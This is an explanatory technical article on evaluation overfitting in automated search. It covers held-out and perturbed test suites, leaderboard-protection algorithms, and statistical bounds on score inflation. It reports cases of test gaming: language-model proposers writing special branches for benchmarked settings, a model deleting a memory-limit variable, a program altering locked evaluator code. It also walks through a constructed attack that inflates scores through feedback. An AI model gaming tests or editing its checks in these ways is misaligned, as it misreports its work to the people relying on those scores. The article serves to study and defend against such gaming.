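# Held-out and adversarially perturbed tests as defences against evaluation overfitting in search-based learning

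## What is evaluation overfitting, and why does search cause it?

In search-based learning, a computer repeatedly proposes solutions to a problem, scores them automatically and builds on the best. Engineers use it to write and repair programs, tune machine learning models and train robot controllers. Each proposed solution is called a candidate, and may be a program, a policy, a model or a recipe for training a model. The evaluator is the code and test cases that score candidates. Evaluation overfitting occurs when a candidate scores well in the evaluator but does badly at the task the evaluator is meant to represent. Search is prone to this because it selects candidates by score alone.

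### The search loop

The simplest search keeps one incumbent, the best-scoring candidate so far. Each round it tests one challenger, a mutated version of the incumbent, which replaces the incumbent only if it scores higher. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) uses this (1+1) strategy in a benchmark where language models try to speed up ten scientific programs that run on an Apple graphics chip. In each round, the model receives the task description, the incumbent and a report on the previous attempt, and writes a new version of the program. The surrounding software compiles this version, runs it on three problem sizes, checks the answers against a reference and measures the speed. A wrong answer at any size makes the score zero. Otherwise the score is the geometric mean, over the three sizes, of the program's speed as a fraction of the hardware's maximum. Most tasks ran for ten rounds.

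Write $c_k$ for the challenger in round $k$, $c^*_k$ for the incumbent after that round and $S$ for the score. The rule is then

$$c^*_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } S(c_k) > S(c^*_{k-1}), \\ c^*_{k-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The rule depends only on $S$, so if $S$ omits something the user cares about, the loop cannot take it into account.

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied the same rule to machine learning research with his system autoresearch. An AI agent edits the script that trains a small language model, then trains the model for about five minutes. It keeps the edit if the error on validation data falls and reverts it otherwise. VentureBeat reported 126 experiments in one overnight run. The gains can be real. In a two-day run of 700 experiments, the agent found 20 improvements, and Fortune (2026) reported that the same 20 changes made a larger model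 train 11% faster. A gain is said to transfer if it holds outside the search's own tests.

Larger systems run the same loop with different parts. Genetic programming keeps a population of programs and creates new ones by mutating and recombining those with the highest scores. In program search with language models, such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a model writes the edits instead of random mutation. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) records 121 runs of four later systems, all of which propose a candidate, evaluate it and feed the result back. In automated machine learning, the candidate is often a configuration, such as a learning rate and a number of layers, and the score is the resulting model's validation error. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the candidate is a policy (a rule for choosing actions)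 or the learning algorithm itself, and the score is the reward it collects, usually in a simulator.

### The sorting program that stopped sorting

GenProg is a genetic programming system that repairs faulty software by generating variants of a program until one passes every test, including those that expose the bug. In *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013), Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, described MIT Lincoln Laboratory's trial of it on a faulty sorting program. By his summary, the tests checked that the output was in sorted order. GenProg's repair made the program output an empty list, which passed because it had no items out of order. The repaired program never sorted anything, whereas the original had failed only some of the time, according to Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

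The tests did not check that the output contained the same items as the input, a requirement that no programmer would think to write down. Adding that check would have blocked this repair, and Weimer notes that more tests did produce better repairs. But looking back on GenProg in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) observe that tests describe only part of the wanted behaviour, and that some program can always satisfy that part without satisfying the rest. A perfect score on the tests that guided a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair is correct. Smith, Barr and colleagues criticised their own field on this point in 2015, arguing that an assessment that reuses the repair tool's tests cannot tell a correct patch from an overfitted one.

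The general definition comes from reinforcement learning. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues applied the term in their 2011 paper *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* to any algorithm that performs well in an empirical evaluation "without performing well in the target distribution". The target distribution is the range of conditions in which the candidate should work, and how likely each one is. For the sorting program, it consists of the lists that users will supply, and success means returning each list complete and in order.

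Whiteson and colleagues modelled a human designer who wants the best score even if the resulting agent generalises badly. They noted that real bias is "typically implicit and unintentional", but made this assumption to find test methods that would hold up even against such a designer. A search loop fits the assumption more closely than any researcher does, because its acceptance rule has no term that penalises an absurd answer, such as an empty list, which a researcher may notice.

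They also separated fitting from overfitting. Fitting means specialising a candidate to the target distribution at the expense of conditions outside it, while overfitting means specialising it to the evaluation at the expense of the target distribution. If users of the sorting program only ever sort whole numbers, a repair that sorts them quickly but fails on text has fitted, and its users have lost nothing. The empty-list repair has overfitted. We can therefore call a candidate overfitted only after saying what it was for, and many disputes about whether a search has "cheated" are disagreements about a target distribution that nobody stated.

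Overfitting also differs by what the candidate has specialised to. In data overfitting, a learned function fits one data set so closely that it fails on new data from the same source. An example would be a sorting program with the answers to five test lists written into its code. In environment overfitting, a learning algorithm suits the evaluator's test environment but does poorly in other environments it was meant to handle. Whiteson and colleagues give the example of Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. An algorithm that already contains the best known policy will outscore every algorithm that has to learn one.

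Fresh data fixes data overfitting but does little to prevent overfitting to an environment. Reinforcement learning researchers rarely need to worry about data overfitting because they usually have a simulator that supplies unlimited data, but the same simulator lets them adjust an algorithm to one environment for as long as they like. As in the Mountain Car case, fresh data would not expose the flaw in the empty-list program, which would pass the same check on a million new lists.

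### Lucky scores and shortcuts

Search selects overfitted candidates in two ways, which call for different remedies. The first is through luck. Most scores vary randomly with the choice of test cases, the division of the data or the timing of a run, so keeping the highest-scoring candidate selects for lucky results as well as real improvements.

Suppose a faulty program sorts a random list correctly 80% of the time, and the evaluator tests each candidate on five new random lists. The program gets a perfect score with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%. If the search makes ten changes that do not affect the program's behaviour, the chance that at least one of the ten resulting programs gets a perfect score is about 98%. The search then keeps that program, because no later candidate can score higher, and reports a complete repair even though the program still fails on one list in five on average.

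In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) measured this effect across a large sample of automated machine learning runs. They reanalysed records from earlier tuning studies, which include both the validation score that guided each search and a separate test score. They excluded runs in which no incumbent (the best configuration found so far by validation score) had improved appreciably on the starting configuration. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the final incumbent also had the best test score of all the incumbents. In about 10%, it had a worse test score than the starting configuration. The searches chose configurations at random or from a fixed grid, so they were not adapting to the scores, which leaves selection among noisy scores as the explanation.

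*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism in AI agents that enter past machine learning competitions. When the random data split differs between candidate solutions, a worse solution can survive because it got a favourable split.

The other way is a shortcut, in which a candidate exploits a regularity in the tests that the target distribution lacks. The empty-list program's score, for example, involves no luck. Lehman and colleagues recount a subtler case, in which researchers evolved small neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. To stop evolution from building in the answers, the researchers changed which objects were edible every generation, but they always alternated food and poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. They were right every time because they simply reversed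 the previous result.

Search often finds shortcuts because many of them are simpler than the intended solution, as Lehman and colleagues point out. GenProg changes programs by deleting, copying and reordering code, and an edit that stops a program from producing output is probably easier to find than one that fixes it. One of its first repairs was to a small web server with a security hole in the function that accepts data from visitors. The five tests mostly checked things like fetching a page, and GenProg deleted the function. With a sixth test added, it found a good repair.

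Repeated testing can distinguish a lucky program from one that exploits a shortcut. On a thousand fresh lists, the program that sorts four times in five will score close to 80%, whatever it scored on its lucky five, while the empty-list program will score 100%. Larger suites and repeated runs therefore reduce the effect of luck, but shortcuts keep working until somebody changes what the tests check or how they present it.

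Neither requires intent. Random mutation uses no knowledge of the tests, and neither did the grid searches in the tuning data. Intent is harder to rule out with language models, because a model can read a task description and reason about how the evaluator will score its work. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) ran three language models in a (1+1) loop without any instruction to exploit the tests, and the winning programs repeatedly contained special branches for the exact settings that the benchmark measured. He concludes that "selection pressure alone produces the gaming". His experiment establishes that gaming can occur without such an instruction. It is weaker evidence about the proposer's reasoning, since one model described its special branch as serving "the benchmark case", and so had plainly taken the benchmark into account. Whether the model intended to game the tests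 hardly matters for defence, because the acceptance rule would have promoted the same code if it had arisen by accident.

### Three kinds of test set

How a search can exploit tests depends on the information it can get about them. This information is called leakage, and three kinds of test set leak it in different ways.

A visible suite is a set of tests that the search, or the model that proposes candidates, can read. It can leak everything about the tests, including the expected answers. If the task is to sort lists, for example, a model that reads the test lists can write their sorted versions directly into the program.

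A hidden search set conceals what the tests contain, but its scores still guide the search and leak information about the tests. Gallego measures this leak in bits. A (1+1) loop that is told only whether the challenger won receives one bit a round, or ten bits in ten rounds. His own software gave the model exact speeds for each of three test settings. At 64 bits a number, those speeds can carry 1,920 bits in ten rounds. The more bits the feedback can carry, the further a score can rise without real improvement. Hiding the tests protects even less against a shortcut that a blind search can find by chance. GenProg selected programs by the number of tests they passed, which was enough to favour a program that returned an empty list.

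*cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, includes an experiment in which a search reduced validation error without improving predictions for a withheld model. A coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. It had results from six models, and its only feedback on each method was the validation error across those six. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, which the researchers had withheld throughout, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One withheld model is a small sample, and the agent could also read the six models' results directly, which may have contributed to the overfitting as much as the repeated scoring did.

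The seventh model served as a held-out suite, a set of tests whose contents and scores never reach the search and which the evaluator uses only after the search has ended. This separation breaks down when developers look at the held-out score, adjust the search and run it again, because the suite then becomes a hidden search set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) found that, across 36,000 model variants, tuning directly on the test data caused significant overfitting on every benchmark, although the ranking of the models barely changed.

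AIRA2 uses all three kinds together. Its agents can read 80% of the labelled data and train their models on it. A further 10% forms a hidden search set, for which the agents see scores but never labels. The system keeps the last 10% out of the search and uses it afterwards to choose the final solution from the candidates. Even this small selection can favour a candidate that scored well by luck, so the reported results come from a fourth set, the competition's test data, whose scores reach neither the agents nor the program that directs them.

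### The two defences

A held-out suite scores the search's winner on tests that the search did not use. A candidate that won by luck tends to score closer to its true quality on these tests, and one that memorised answers has none for them. Whiteson and colleagues tuned their reinforcement learning agents by choosing among 3,024 configurations of each method on 25 environments, then tested the winner on 100 others. They also distinguished open designs, in which the designer knows the distribution behind the tests, from secret ones. But a shortcut still works if the new tests share the regularity it exploits, so the empty-list program would pass on a million new lists. The second defence is to perturb the tests so that a sound solution still passes and a shortcut fails. For the neural networks, this meant presenting food and poison in random order. For the sorting program, it would mean requiring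 the output to hold exactly the items of the input. Evaluators can use perturbed tests during the search to remove the reward for the shortcut, or keep them for the held-out suite to check whether the winner depends on it.

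## How far can search raise a score without improving anything?

Suppose a search proposes 1,000 equally good programs, each of which would pass exactly half of all possible tests. The evaluator scores every program on 100 random tests, and the search keeps the top scorer. That program will typically have passed about 66 tests, which overstates its quality by 16 percentage points. A search that also learns from its scores can inflate them much further, depending on how much feedback it receives.

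### Choosing the best of many equals

The 16 points come from the spread of the scores. The number of tests that one of these programs passes is approximately normally distributed, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$. About one in 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies more than 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 1,000 programs should score near there. More exactly, the expected value of the largest of 1,000 independent draws is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which is $3.24 \times 5 \approx 16$ points.

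The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. With a million equally good programs, the best score is expected to be 4.86 standard deviations, or 24 points, too high. Adding tests reduces the inflation faster, because the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of tests. On 10,000 tests the standard deviation is half a point, and the best of 1,000 programs is expected to score only 1.6 points too high. The calculation assumes that the programs pass and fail independently. Mutated copies of one incumbent tend to fail the same tests, so their scores are correlated and the best score is less inflated.

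Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound turn this estimate into a guarantee. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $N$ independent results, each between 0 and 1, differs from its true value by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 N}$. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. For $m$ candidates, the chance that any score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most $2m\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 N}$. At 95% confidence, about 2,100 tests are enough to put all 1,000 scores within five percentage points of their true values, and about 3,500 are enough for a million candidates.

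### Why learning from the scores makes it worse

This guarantee holds only if the list of candidates exists before anyone draws the tests. A search loop breaks that condition, because each proposal depends on earlier scores and so, indirectly, on the tests.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows the difference between raising a score and improving predictions. It is set on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Participants submit predicted labels, such as yes or no for each item, and a public leaderboard shows how well they did on part of the hidden answers. The attacker submits many random guesses, keeps those that scored at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each label.

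Each submission that the attacker keeps is right on slightly more than half of the hidden labels by luck, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 random submissions scored on 4,000 labels, the best single submission would score about 2.6 points above 50%. The 500 or so submissions that pass the cut would be right on about 50.6% of the labels on average, and a vote among them would score about 11 points above 50%. The vote's accuracy on any other labels would still be 50%. In general, picking the best of $T$ random submissions scored on $N$ labels gains on the order of $\sqrt{\ln T / N}$, while combining them gains on the order of $\sqrt{T/N}$.

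The same thing can happen to an analyst who follows ordinary practice and doesn't mean to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes. The labels were random, so no method could truly predict better than 50%. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined 500 of them into a simple classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%. The analyst had used the holdout set to choose the attributes, so it could no longer measure the classifier's accuracy fairly.

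### A limit set by the feedback

Gallego adapts a standard argument from this field to limit the inflation in any search loop. It uses these quantities:

- $N$ is the number of tests, drawn independently from the target distribution.
- $B$ is the range of possible scores on one test, the highest minus the lowest.
- $S(c)$ is candidate $c$'s average score on the $N$ tests, and $J(c)$ is its true score, the average over the whole target distribution.
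- $T$ is the number of rounds.
- $k$ is the total feedback in bits. A round whose feedback can take $q$ different values adds $\log_2 q$ bits, so a plain win or loss adds one.
- $\beta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.

The derivation has four steps.

1. Draw a tree of everything the search might do. Fix the search's own random choices first, so that its next proposal depends only on the feedback so far. With win-or-lose feedback, there is one possible first candidate, two possible second candidates, four possible third candidates and so on. The tests determine which path the search takes through this tree, but the tree itself is the same whatever the tests are. Including the starting incumbent, it holds at most $2^{k+1}$ candidates.
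2. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to one candidate in the tree. Only overstatement matters here, so the one-sided form is enough: $P(S(c) - J(c) > r) \le e^{-2Nr^2/B^2}$.
3. Apply the union bound to the whole tree. The chance that any candidate in it has a score more than $r$ too high is at most $2^{k+1} e^{-2Nr^2/B^2}$.
4. Set this equal to $\beta$ and solve for $r$:

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

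With probability at least $1-\beta$, no candidate that the search proposes has a measured score more than $r$ above its true score. Each extra bit of feedback doubles the size of the tree and so adds $\ln 2$ to the numerator. The formula does not depend on the proposer's skill or intentions, so it holds equally for random mutation and for a language model that is trying to cheat.

Dwork and colleagues prove a more general version, called a description-length bound. A procedure examines the tests and then passes on one of $M$ possible messages. If a bad outcome has probability at most $\beta$ for each message fixed in advance, its probability is at most $M\beta$ when the procedure chooses the message. A short message therefore keeps this probability low, however heavily the procedure used the tests. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies this bound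 to AI agents that do machine learning research. One agent searches with full access to validation scores, and a second agent rebuilds the model using only the training data and a short written summary of the first agent's strategy. The bound covers the rebuilt model because information about the validation data could reach it only through the summary.

The bound holds only if $k$ counts every route by which information reaches the search. As Bertran and colleagues point out, a language model that memorised some of the test data during its original training has a route that nobody counted. The bound also covers only inflation from luck, so it does not rule out shortcuts. GenProg's empty-list program has a perfect true score on the sortedness check, so its measured score is not inflated.

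### Ten rounds on three configurations

Gallego's own experiments show how demanding the bound is. Take his ten rounds on three configurations, or settings of the task, with $\beta = 0.05$. If each round returned only one bit, then $k = 10$ and

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{11 \ln 2 + \ln 20}{6}} \approx 1.33B.$$

This guarantees nothing, because a score cannot be wrong by more than its range $B$. With the full numerical feedback that his software returned, $k$ rises to 1,920 and $r$ to about $14.9B$.

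Solving the formula for $N$ shows that the evaluator would need about 530 configurations with one-bit feedback, and about 67,000 with full numerical feedback, to guarantee that scores are accurate to within a tenth of their range.

Even without search, three configurations would be too few to score a single program, since Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of $0.71B$. The figure of 67,000 is higher than necessary because it assumes that all 64 bits of every reported speed could carry information. Rounding each speed to 10 bits, a precision of about a tenth of a percent, would cut $k$ to 300 and the requirement to about 10,600 configurations. The formula describes an idealised version of Gallego's experiment, because his three configurations were fixed, not drawn at random. The real experiment was easier to game, since a program could contain a special branch for each configuration.

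### An attack that reaches the limit

Gallego constructs an attack whose gain grows at the same rate as this upper limit, which shows that the limit is not far too pessimistic. The attack needs only one-bit feedback on which of two programs scored higher.

The attack assumes that a program can tell which of $m$ equally likely groups a test belongs to, and can perform better or worse on each group as its author chooses. A sorting program scored on speed could do this by checking the length of the list and running slower code for some lengths. Let $\sigma$ be the amount by which the program can raise or lower its score on a group, relative to a reference program that scores the same on every test.

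1. Arrange the $m$ groups in pairs.
2. For each pair, submit a program that scores $\sigma$ higher than the reference on the first group, $\sigma$ lower on the second and the same everywhere else. Ask whether it beats the reference.
3. The answer reveals which of the two groups has more tests in the evaluator's sample. If the sample happens to contain six short lists and two long ones, for example, the program that favours short lists wins.
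4. After $m/2$ questions, build a final program that does better on the larger group in every pair and worse on the smaller one.

All the groups are equally likely in the target distribution, so the final program's gains and losses cancel and its true score equals the reference program's. Its measured score is higher because, in every pair, it does well on the group with more tests in the sample. Each group has about $N/m$ tests, and by chance the two groups in a pair differ by about $\sqrt{N/m}$ tests. Each extra test adds $\sigma/N$ to the measured score, so the total gain over the $m/2$ pairs is of order $\sigma\sqrt{m/N}$.

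Gallego proves that the expected gain is at least $\frac{1}{8}\sigma\sqrt{m/N}$ when each group has at least four tests, and in his simulations it was about $0.56\,\sigma\sqrt{m/N}$. With 48 tests in 12 groups, six one-bit answers raised a program's measured score by 14 points on a 100-point scale without changing its true score. The attack receives $k = m/2$ bits, so its gain grows as $\sqrt{k/N}$, just as $r$ does. Therefore, no proof could give a limit that grows more slowly for every search. A better guarantee has to assume something about the search or the programs, for instance that the programs cannot recognise the tests, a case Gallego analyses separately.

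The assumption is easily met in his benchmark, where the evaluator passes each configuration's settings to the program as it runs. But the attack is deliberately constructed. It compares every program with a fixed reference, whereas a (1+1) loop compares each challenger with an incumbent that changes, and nothing would particularly lead an ordinary search to use its rounds to count tests. Finding out how close real searches come to the limit requires experiments on repeated use of a test set.

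### Using fresh tests, or returning less

The simplest remedy is to draw new tests every round. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019) use this as the baseline for ease.ml/meter, a system that monitors test-set overuse. At the accuracy of the example above, ten rounds would take about 265 new tests each, or 2,650 in total, whereas one set that the evaluator reuses with one-bit answers would take 530. Each further round of one-bit feedback adds only about 35 tests. The system therefore keeps one test set, limits what developers learn from it, and alerts them to replace it when the description-length bound no longer guarantees the accuracy they want.

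The other remedies all reuse one set of tests and reduce what the search learns from it. Results on this set still guide the search, so it is a hidden search set in the terms used here, although the remedies' designers call it a holdout.

**The Ladder.** Blum and Hardt designed this algorithm for competition leaderboards. It reports a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. In terms of error, where lower is better, it works as follows:

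1. Choose a step size $\eta$, and set the best reported error to infinity.
2. Measure the new submission's error on the hidden tests.
3. If it is lower than the best reported error by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$, report it and make it the new best.
4. Otherwise, report the old best again.

Under the Ladder, a participant whose submission fails to improve by $\eta$ learns nothing else about it. This withholds most of the information that the majority-vote attack uses to tell which poor guesses were slightly better than others. In Blum and Hardt's simulation with 4,000 hidden labels, even a version of the attack they had adjusted to exploit the Ladder gained no more than chance would explain.

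The proof counts the possible feedback histories. An error between 0 and 1 can fall by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times, so a record of the feedback needs to list only the rounds where it fell and the values reported in them. With $\eta = 0.05$, the record fits in about 360 bits for 1,000 submissions and about 580 bits for a million. The tree argument then applies as before. Blum and Hardt show that, with a well-chosen step $\eta$, the reported best error is very likely to be within order $(\ln(TN)/N)^{1/3}$ of the true error of the best submission so far.

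The guarantee covers only the best submission, and it requires large test sets. At this step size, keeping the reported best accurate to within ten points takes about 50,000 tests after 1,000 submissions and about 81,000 after a million. One-bit answers need fewer tests for a short search, but the Ladder needs fewer for a long one, since a million unrestricted one-bit answers would require about 35 million tests for the same accuracy.

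The Ladder has no limit on submissions, but it stops rewarding progress once the remaining improvements are smaller than $\eta$. Blum and Hardt also offer a version without a fixed step, which requires an improvement larger than the typical random difference between the two submissions' scores. They describe its statistical test as mainly a heuristic. A participant with several accounts weakens the protection, because each account gets its own feedback. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel search loops that share their results on the same hidden tests would presumably create the same problem.

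Bertran and colleagues use a stricter version that suits a (1+1) loop. It returns one bit, whether the candidate beat the running best, and stops after a set number of rounds or improvements. Most rounds in such a loop fail, so the feedback carries less than one bit of information per round. A run of 50 rounds has only about 14 million possible histories up to the seventh improvement, which is 24 bits rather than 50. With 5,000 tests, the error is guaranteed to be at most 2.4 percentage points for the first incumbent and 4.7 points for the seventh.

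**The reusable holdout.** Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, suits a search that has a visible suite as well as a hidden one. It uses the hidden tests mainly to check whether a candidate has overfitted the visible ones. For each candidate, it does the following:

1. Compute the candidate's average score on the visible suite and on the hidden set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, return the visible score.
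3. Otherwise, return the hidden score with random noise added, and subtract one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

In the second step, the search receives only confirmation that the visible score was about right. The noise makes the answers differentially private, which means that replacing any single test would barely change the probability of any answer. If the search cannot detect whether a particular test is in the set, it cannot fit its candidates to that test.

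Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true score until the budget runs out. The number of candidates can be exponentially large in the number of hidden tests, but the budget must stay below roughly the square of the number of hidden tests. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout reported the classifier's accuracy to within its threshold of four points. It also let the analyst find a good classifier when 20 of the attributes were related to the label. These runs used smaller settings than the proof requires, so they support the method in practice but do not confirm the guarantee.

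The budget runs out when too many candidates overfit the visible tests. This is a serious drawback for program search, because a proposer that reads those tests may produce many candidates in a row that memorise them, each using one unit of the budget.

*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) avoids this problem by reporting only whether each hypothesis passed on the hidden data, and by stopping once a few have passed. Rejections then reveal almost nothing about the hidden data. For example, if a program repair tool may test up to 1,000 patches and stops at the first one that passes, there are only 1,001 possible outcomes, because either one of the 1,000 patches passes first or none does. The tool therefore learns about 10 bits, even if it receives 1,000 answers. Nakkiran and Błasiok show that the hidden data can reject exponentially many false hypotheses in this way. The method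 limits the number of passes, and a search that relies on gradual improvements in a score would learn too little from it to make progress.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

These methods work partly because they leave most questions unanswered. An evaluator that had to score every candidate accurately would face a limit on how many it could score. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient algorithm with $N$ samples can give accurate answers to more than about $N^3$ questions when each question may depend on earlier answers. If the questions are fixed in advance, reporting the averages works for exponentially many. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about $N^2$, which nearly matches what known algorithms achieve.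 Both results assume, as most of cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. When each sample has enough attributes, the limits hold even with unlimited computing power.

Both proofs construct a questioner who works out which samples the algorithm holds. In Hardt and Ullman's version, the questioner needs roughly $N^2$ questions to identify one sample, then leaves that sample out of later questions and repeats the process. Once the questioner knows almost all the samples, they can easily find a question that the algorithm answers badly. The technique comes from codes for tracing pirated films, which use hidden marks in a leaked copy to identify the customers who leaked it.

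This questioner fully knows the target distribution and tries to defeat the algorithm, so the result describes the worst case. It does not apply to the Ladder, because the Ladder's guarantee covers only the accuracy of the best submission so far.

A held-out suite avoids the problem because it gives the search no feedback. If the evaluator uses it only once, on the search's winner, the tree shrinks to one candidate. Certifying that winner's score to within a tenth of the score range then takes about 150 tests, regardless of how many rounds the search ran or how much feedback it received from other tests.

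## How is a held-out suite built so that the search never sees it?

Suppose a courier company uses search to find a program that packs parcels into crates. The program receives the crates' weight limit and a list of parcels, and it scores higher the fewer crates it uses. The search tests are three fixed lists of 256, 512 and 1,024 parcels. Every crate holds 100 kg, and the parcels' weights are spread evenly from 20 to 70 kg. One list includes fragile parcels, which need padded crates, and another includes chilled ones, which need refrigerated crates. A held-out suite must differ from these lists in some way, and the difference determines which shortcuts it can expose.

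### What to withhold

| What is new | Held-out test | Shortcut it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Different lists of 512 parcels | Stored packings for the three search lists |
| A parameter value | Crates that hold 137 kg | A built-in table of weights that add up to 100 kg |
| Size | A list of 730 parcels | Careful packing for lists of 256, 512 and 1,024 parcels, and one parcel per crate for any other length |
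| Data distribution | Mostly light parcels and a few very heavy ones | A rule that works only when heavy and light parcels are equally common |
| A combination of known features | Parcels that are both fragile and chilled | Code that checks for one property and then skips the other |
| The whole environment | Real parcels on real scales | Overfilled crates that pass because the simulator rounds weights down |

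New lists of the same kind are the easiest tests to make, but they expose the least overfitting, because a program with the built-in table would pack them as well as it packed the search lists.

Gallego withheld one setting per task in two benchmarks for graphics-chip programs, the scientific one described earlier and a second with 12 cryptographic tasks. The withheld setting had a new size, a new parameter value or a new data distribution. Testing on a new size exposed overfitting in a program for the Fourier transform, a standard operation in signal processing. The program had fast code for the sizes in the search tests and used a much slower method for the rest. It ran 2.95 times as fast as the starting program on the search tests, but only 0.23 times as fast on the held-out size.

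A held-out test with a different data distribution can expose overfitting even in a program that has no special branches. One of the cryptographic tasks distributes numbers among buckets, and the search tests spread them evenly. Two winning programs adopted methods suited to an even spread and ran 8.36 and 6.87 times as fast as the starting program. On a held-out test that sent most of the numbers to a few buckets, they ran only 1.18 and 1.02 times as fast.

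Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) withhold whole environments and data sets in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*. Their system, DiscoGen, sets tasks in which an AI agent must invent part of a machine learning algorithm. For example, the agent might develop a training method on one simulated robot and one video game, and the evaluator then tests it on a different robot and a different game. Many attempts failed, often because the code had syntax errors or worked only on data with the same dimensions as the development data.

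The exact value of a held-out size or other numerical setting matters because a program may have special code for certain values. Two of Gallego's winning programs for physics simulations had special branches for grids whose width was a power of two, such as 256 or 1,024. The held-out grids were 192 and 1,536 wide, so neither program had a branch for them. If he had chosen 512, he might have tested a branch that a model had already written. For the same reason, 730 parcels make a better held-out test than 2,048.

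Changing several things at once widens the test but makes a failure harder to explain. One of Gallego's held-out settings changed both the degree of a polynomial and the number system used for the arithmetic. In that setting, two winning programs ran slower than the starting program. Gallego had to read their code to find that one had specialised in the old degree and the other in the old number system. With a separate test for each change, the scores alone would have shown this.

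Every held-out variation should belong to the target distribution. For example, if a company will only ever use 100 kg crates, the suite should leave out a test with a 137 kg crate.

The held-out suite must also measure the quantity that the search improved. Nine of Gallego's winning programs had specialised in the search's settings to run faster. On the held-out setting, eight of the nine ran slower than the starting program, but a suite that checked only the answers would have passed all nine because their answers were still correct. In the packing task, a program that gives each parcel its own crate would pass a check that every parcel is in a crate and no crate is overweight. The evaluator should therefore count crates, and should also run the starting program on the same lists, since a held-out list may be harder to pack.

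### Keeping the tests away from the search

The evaluator should score candidates on the held-out tests in a separate process, and the test files should be stored where neither the search nor a candidate can open them. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guidance page for AlphaEvolve users, recommends keeping the scoring code in a file that the language model cannot see and rejecting any program that uses certain functions, including those that access the operating system or inspect other code. A packing program with access to such functions could read the held-out lists.

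Many systems let the search edit one marked part of a program and treat the rest as fixed. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used three such systems on problems in computer systems research and found more cheating when the model could rewrite the whole file. In one task, the model deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and the program caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. They therefore recommend starting with small edits, which can leave the fixed code out of reach.

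Small edits are safe only if the software ensures that they stay within the code marked as editable. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to search for ways to shrink a language model's working memory. OpenEvolve did not check this, and the best-scoring program of one long run had changed locked code, so the researchers discarded it and reported an earlier one. Google Cloud's page advises checking that the fixed code is unchanged. DiscoGen replaces all fixed files with clean copies before the held-out tests, which undoes any changes, even unnoticed ones.

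DiscoGen also creates the code for the held-out data sets only after the search has ended, so the agent cannot find it during the search. The courier company could get similar protection by testing the winner on next month's orders.

A task description can reveal the tests even when the test files are secure. Three of Gallego's 12 cryptographic task descriptions accidentally disclosed the held-out setting, and in each of those tasks at least one winning program had a branch for that setting. A description of the packing task should therefore give the crate capacity as anything from 50 to 500 kg, because "100 or 137 kg" would reveal the held-out value.

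Nothing from the held-out suite should influence the search. Error messages and running times should not reach it, and a low held-out score should not be a reason to extend it. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) used a separate process that repeatedly copied the agent's current network, scored it on test levels and sent nothing back to the training. But the researchers could still see the test scores during training, and using them to decide when to stop would let the test levels influence the final agent.

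The search can still get detailed feedback from its own tests, though more detail does not always help. Cheng and colleagues compared three levels of feedback on the task of scheduling computing jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider may withdraw at any time. Programs cut costs by 7.7% when the model received only the total cost, by 13.0% when it received the five worst cases, and by 10.2% when it received a full breakdown of every case. They attribute the smaller saving with the full breakdown to overfitting, although the extra text may also have distracted the model.

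The company should divide its tests once, before the search starts. If it divided them again after a disappointing result, tests that had already guided the search could end up in the held-out suite. It should also keep similar tests together, either all in the search or all held out. For example, if a regular customer sends nearly the same parcels every week, a program that memorised one week's packing would also do well on a held-out test from the next week.

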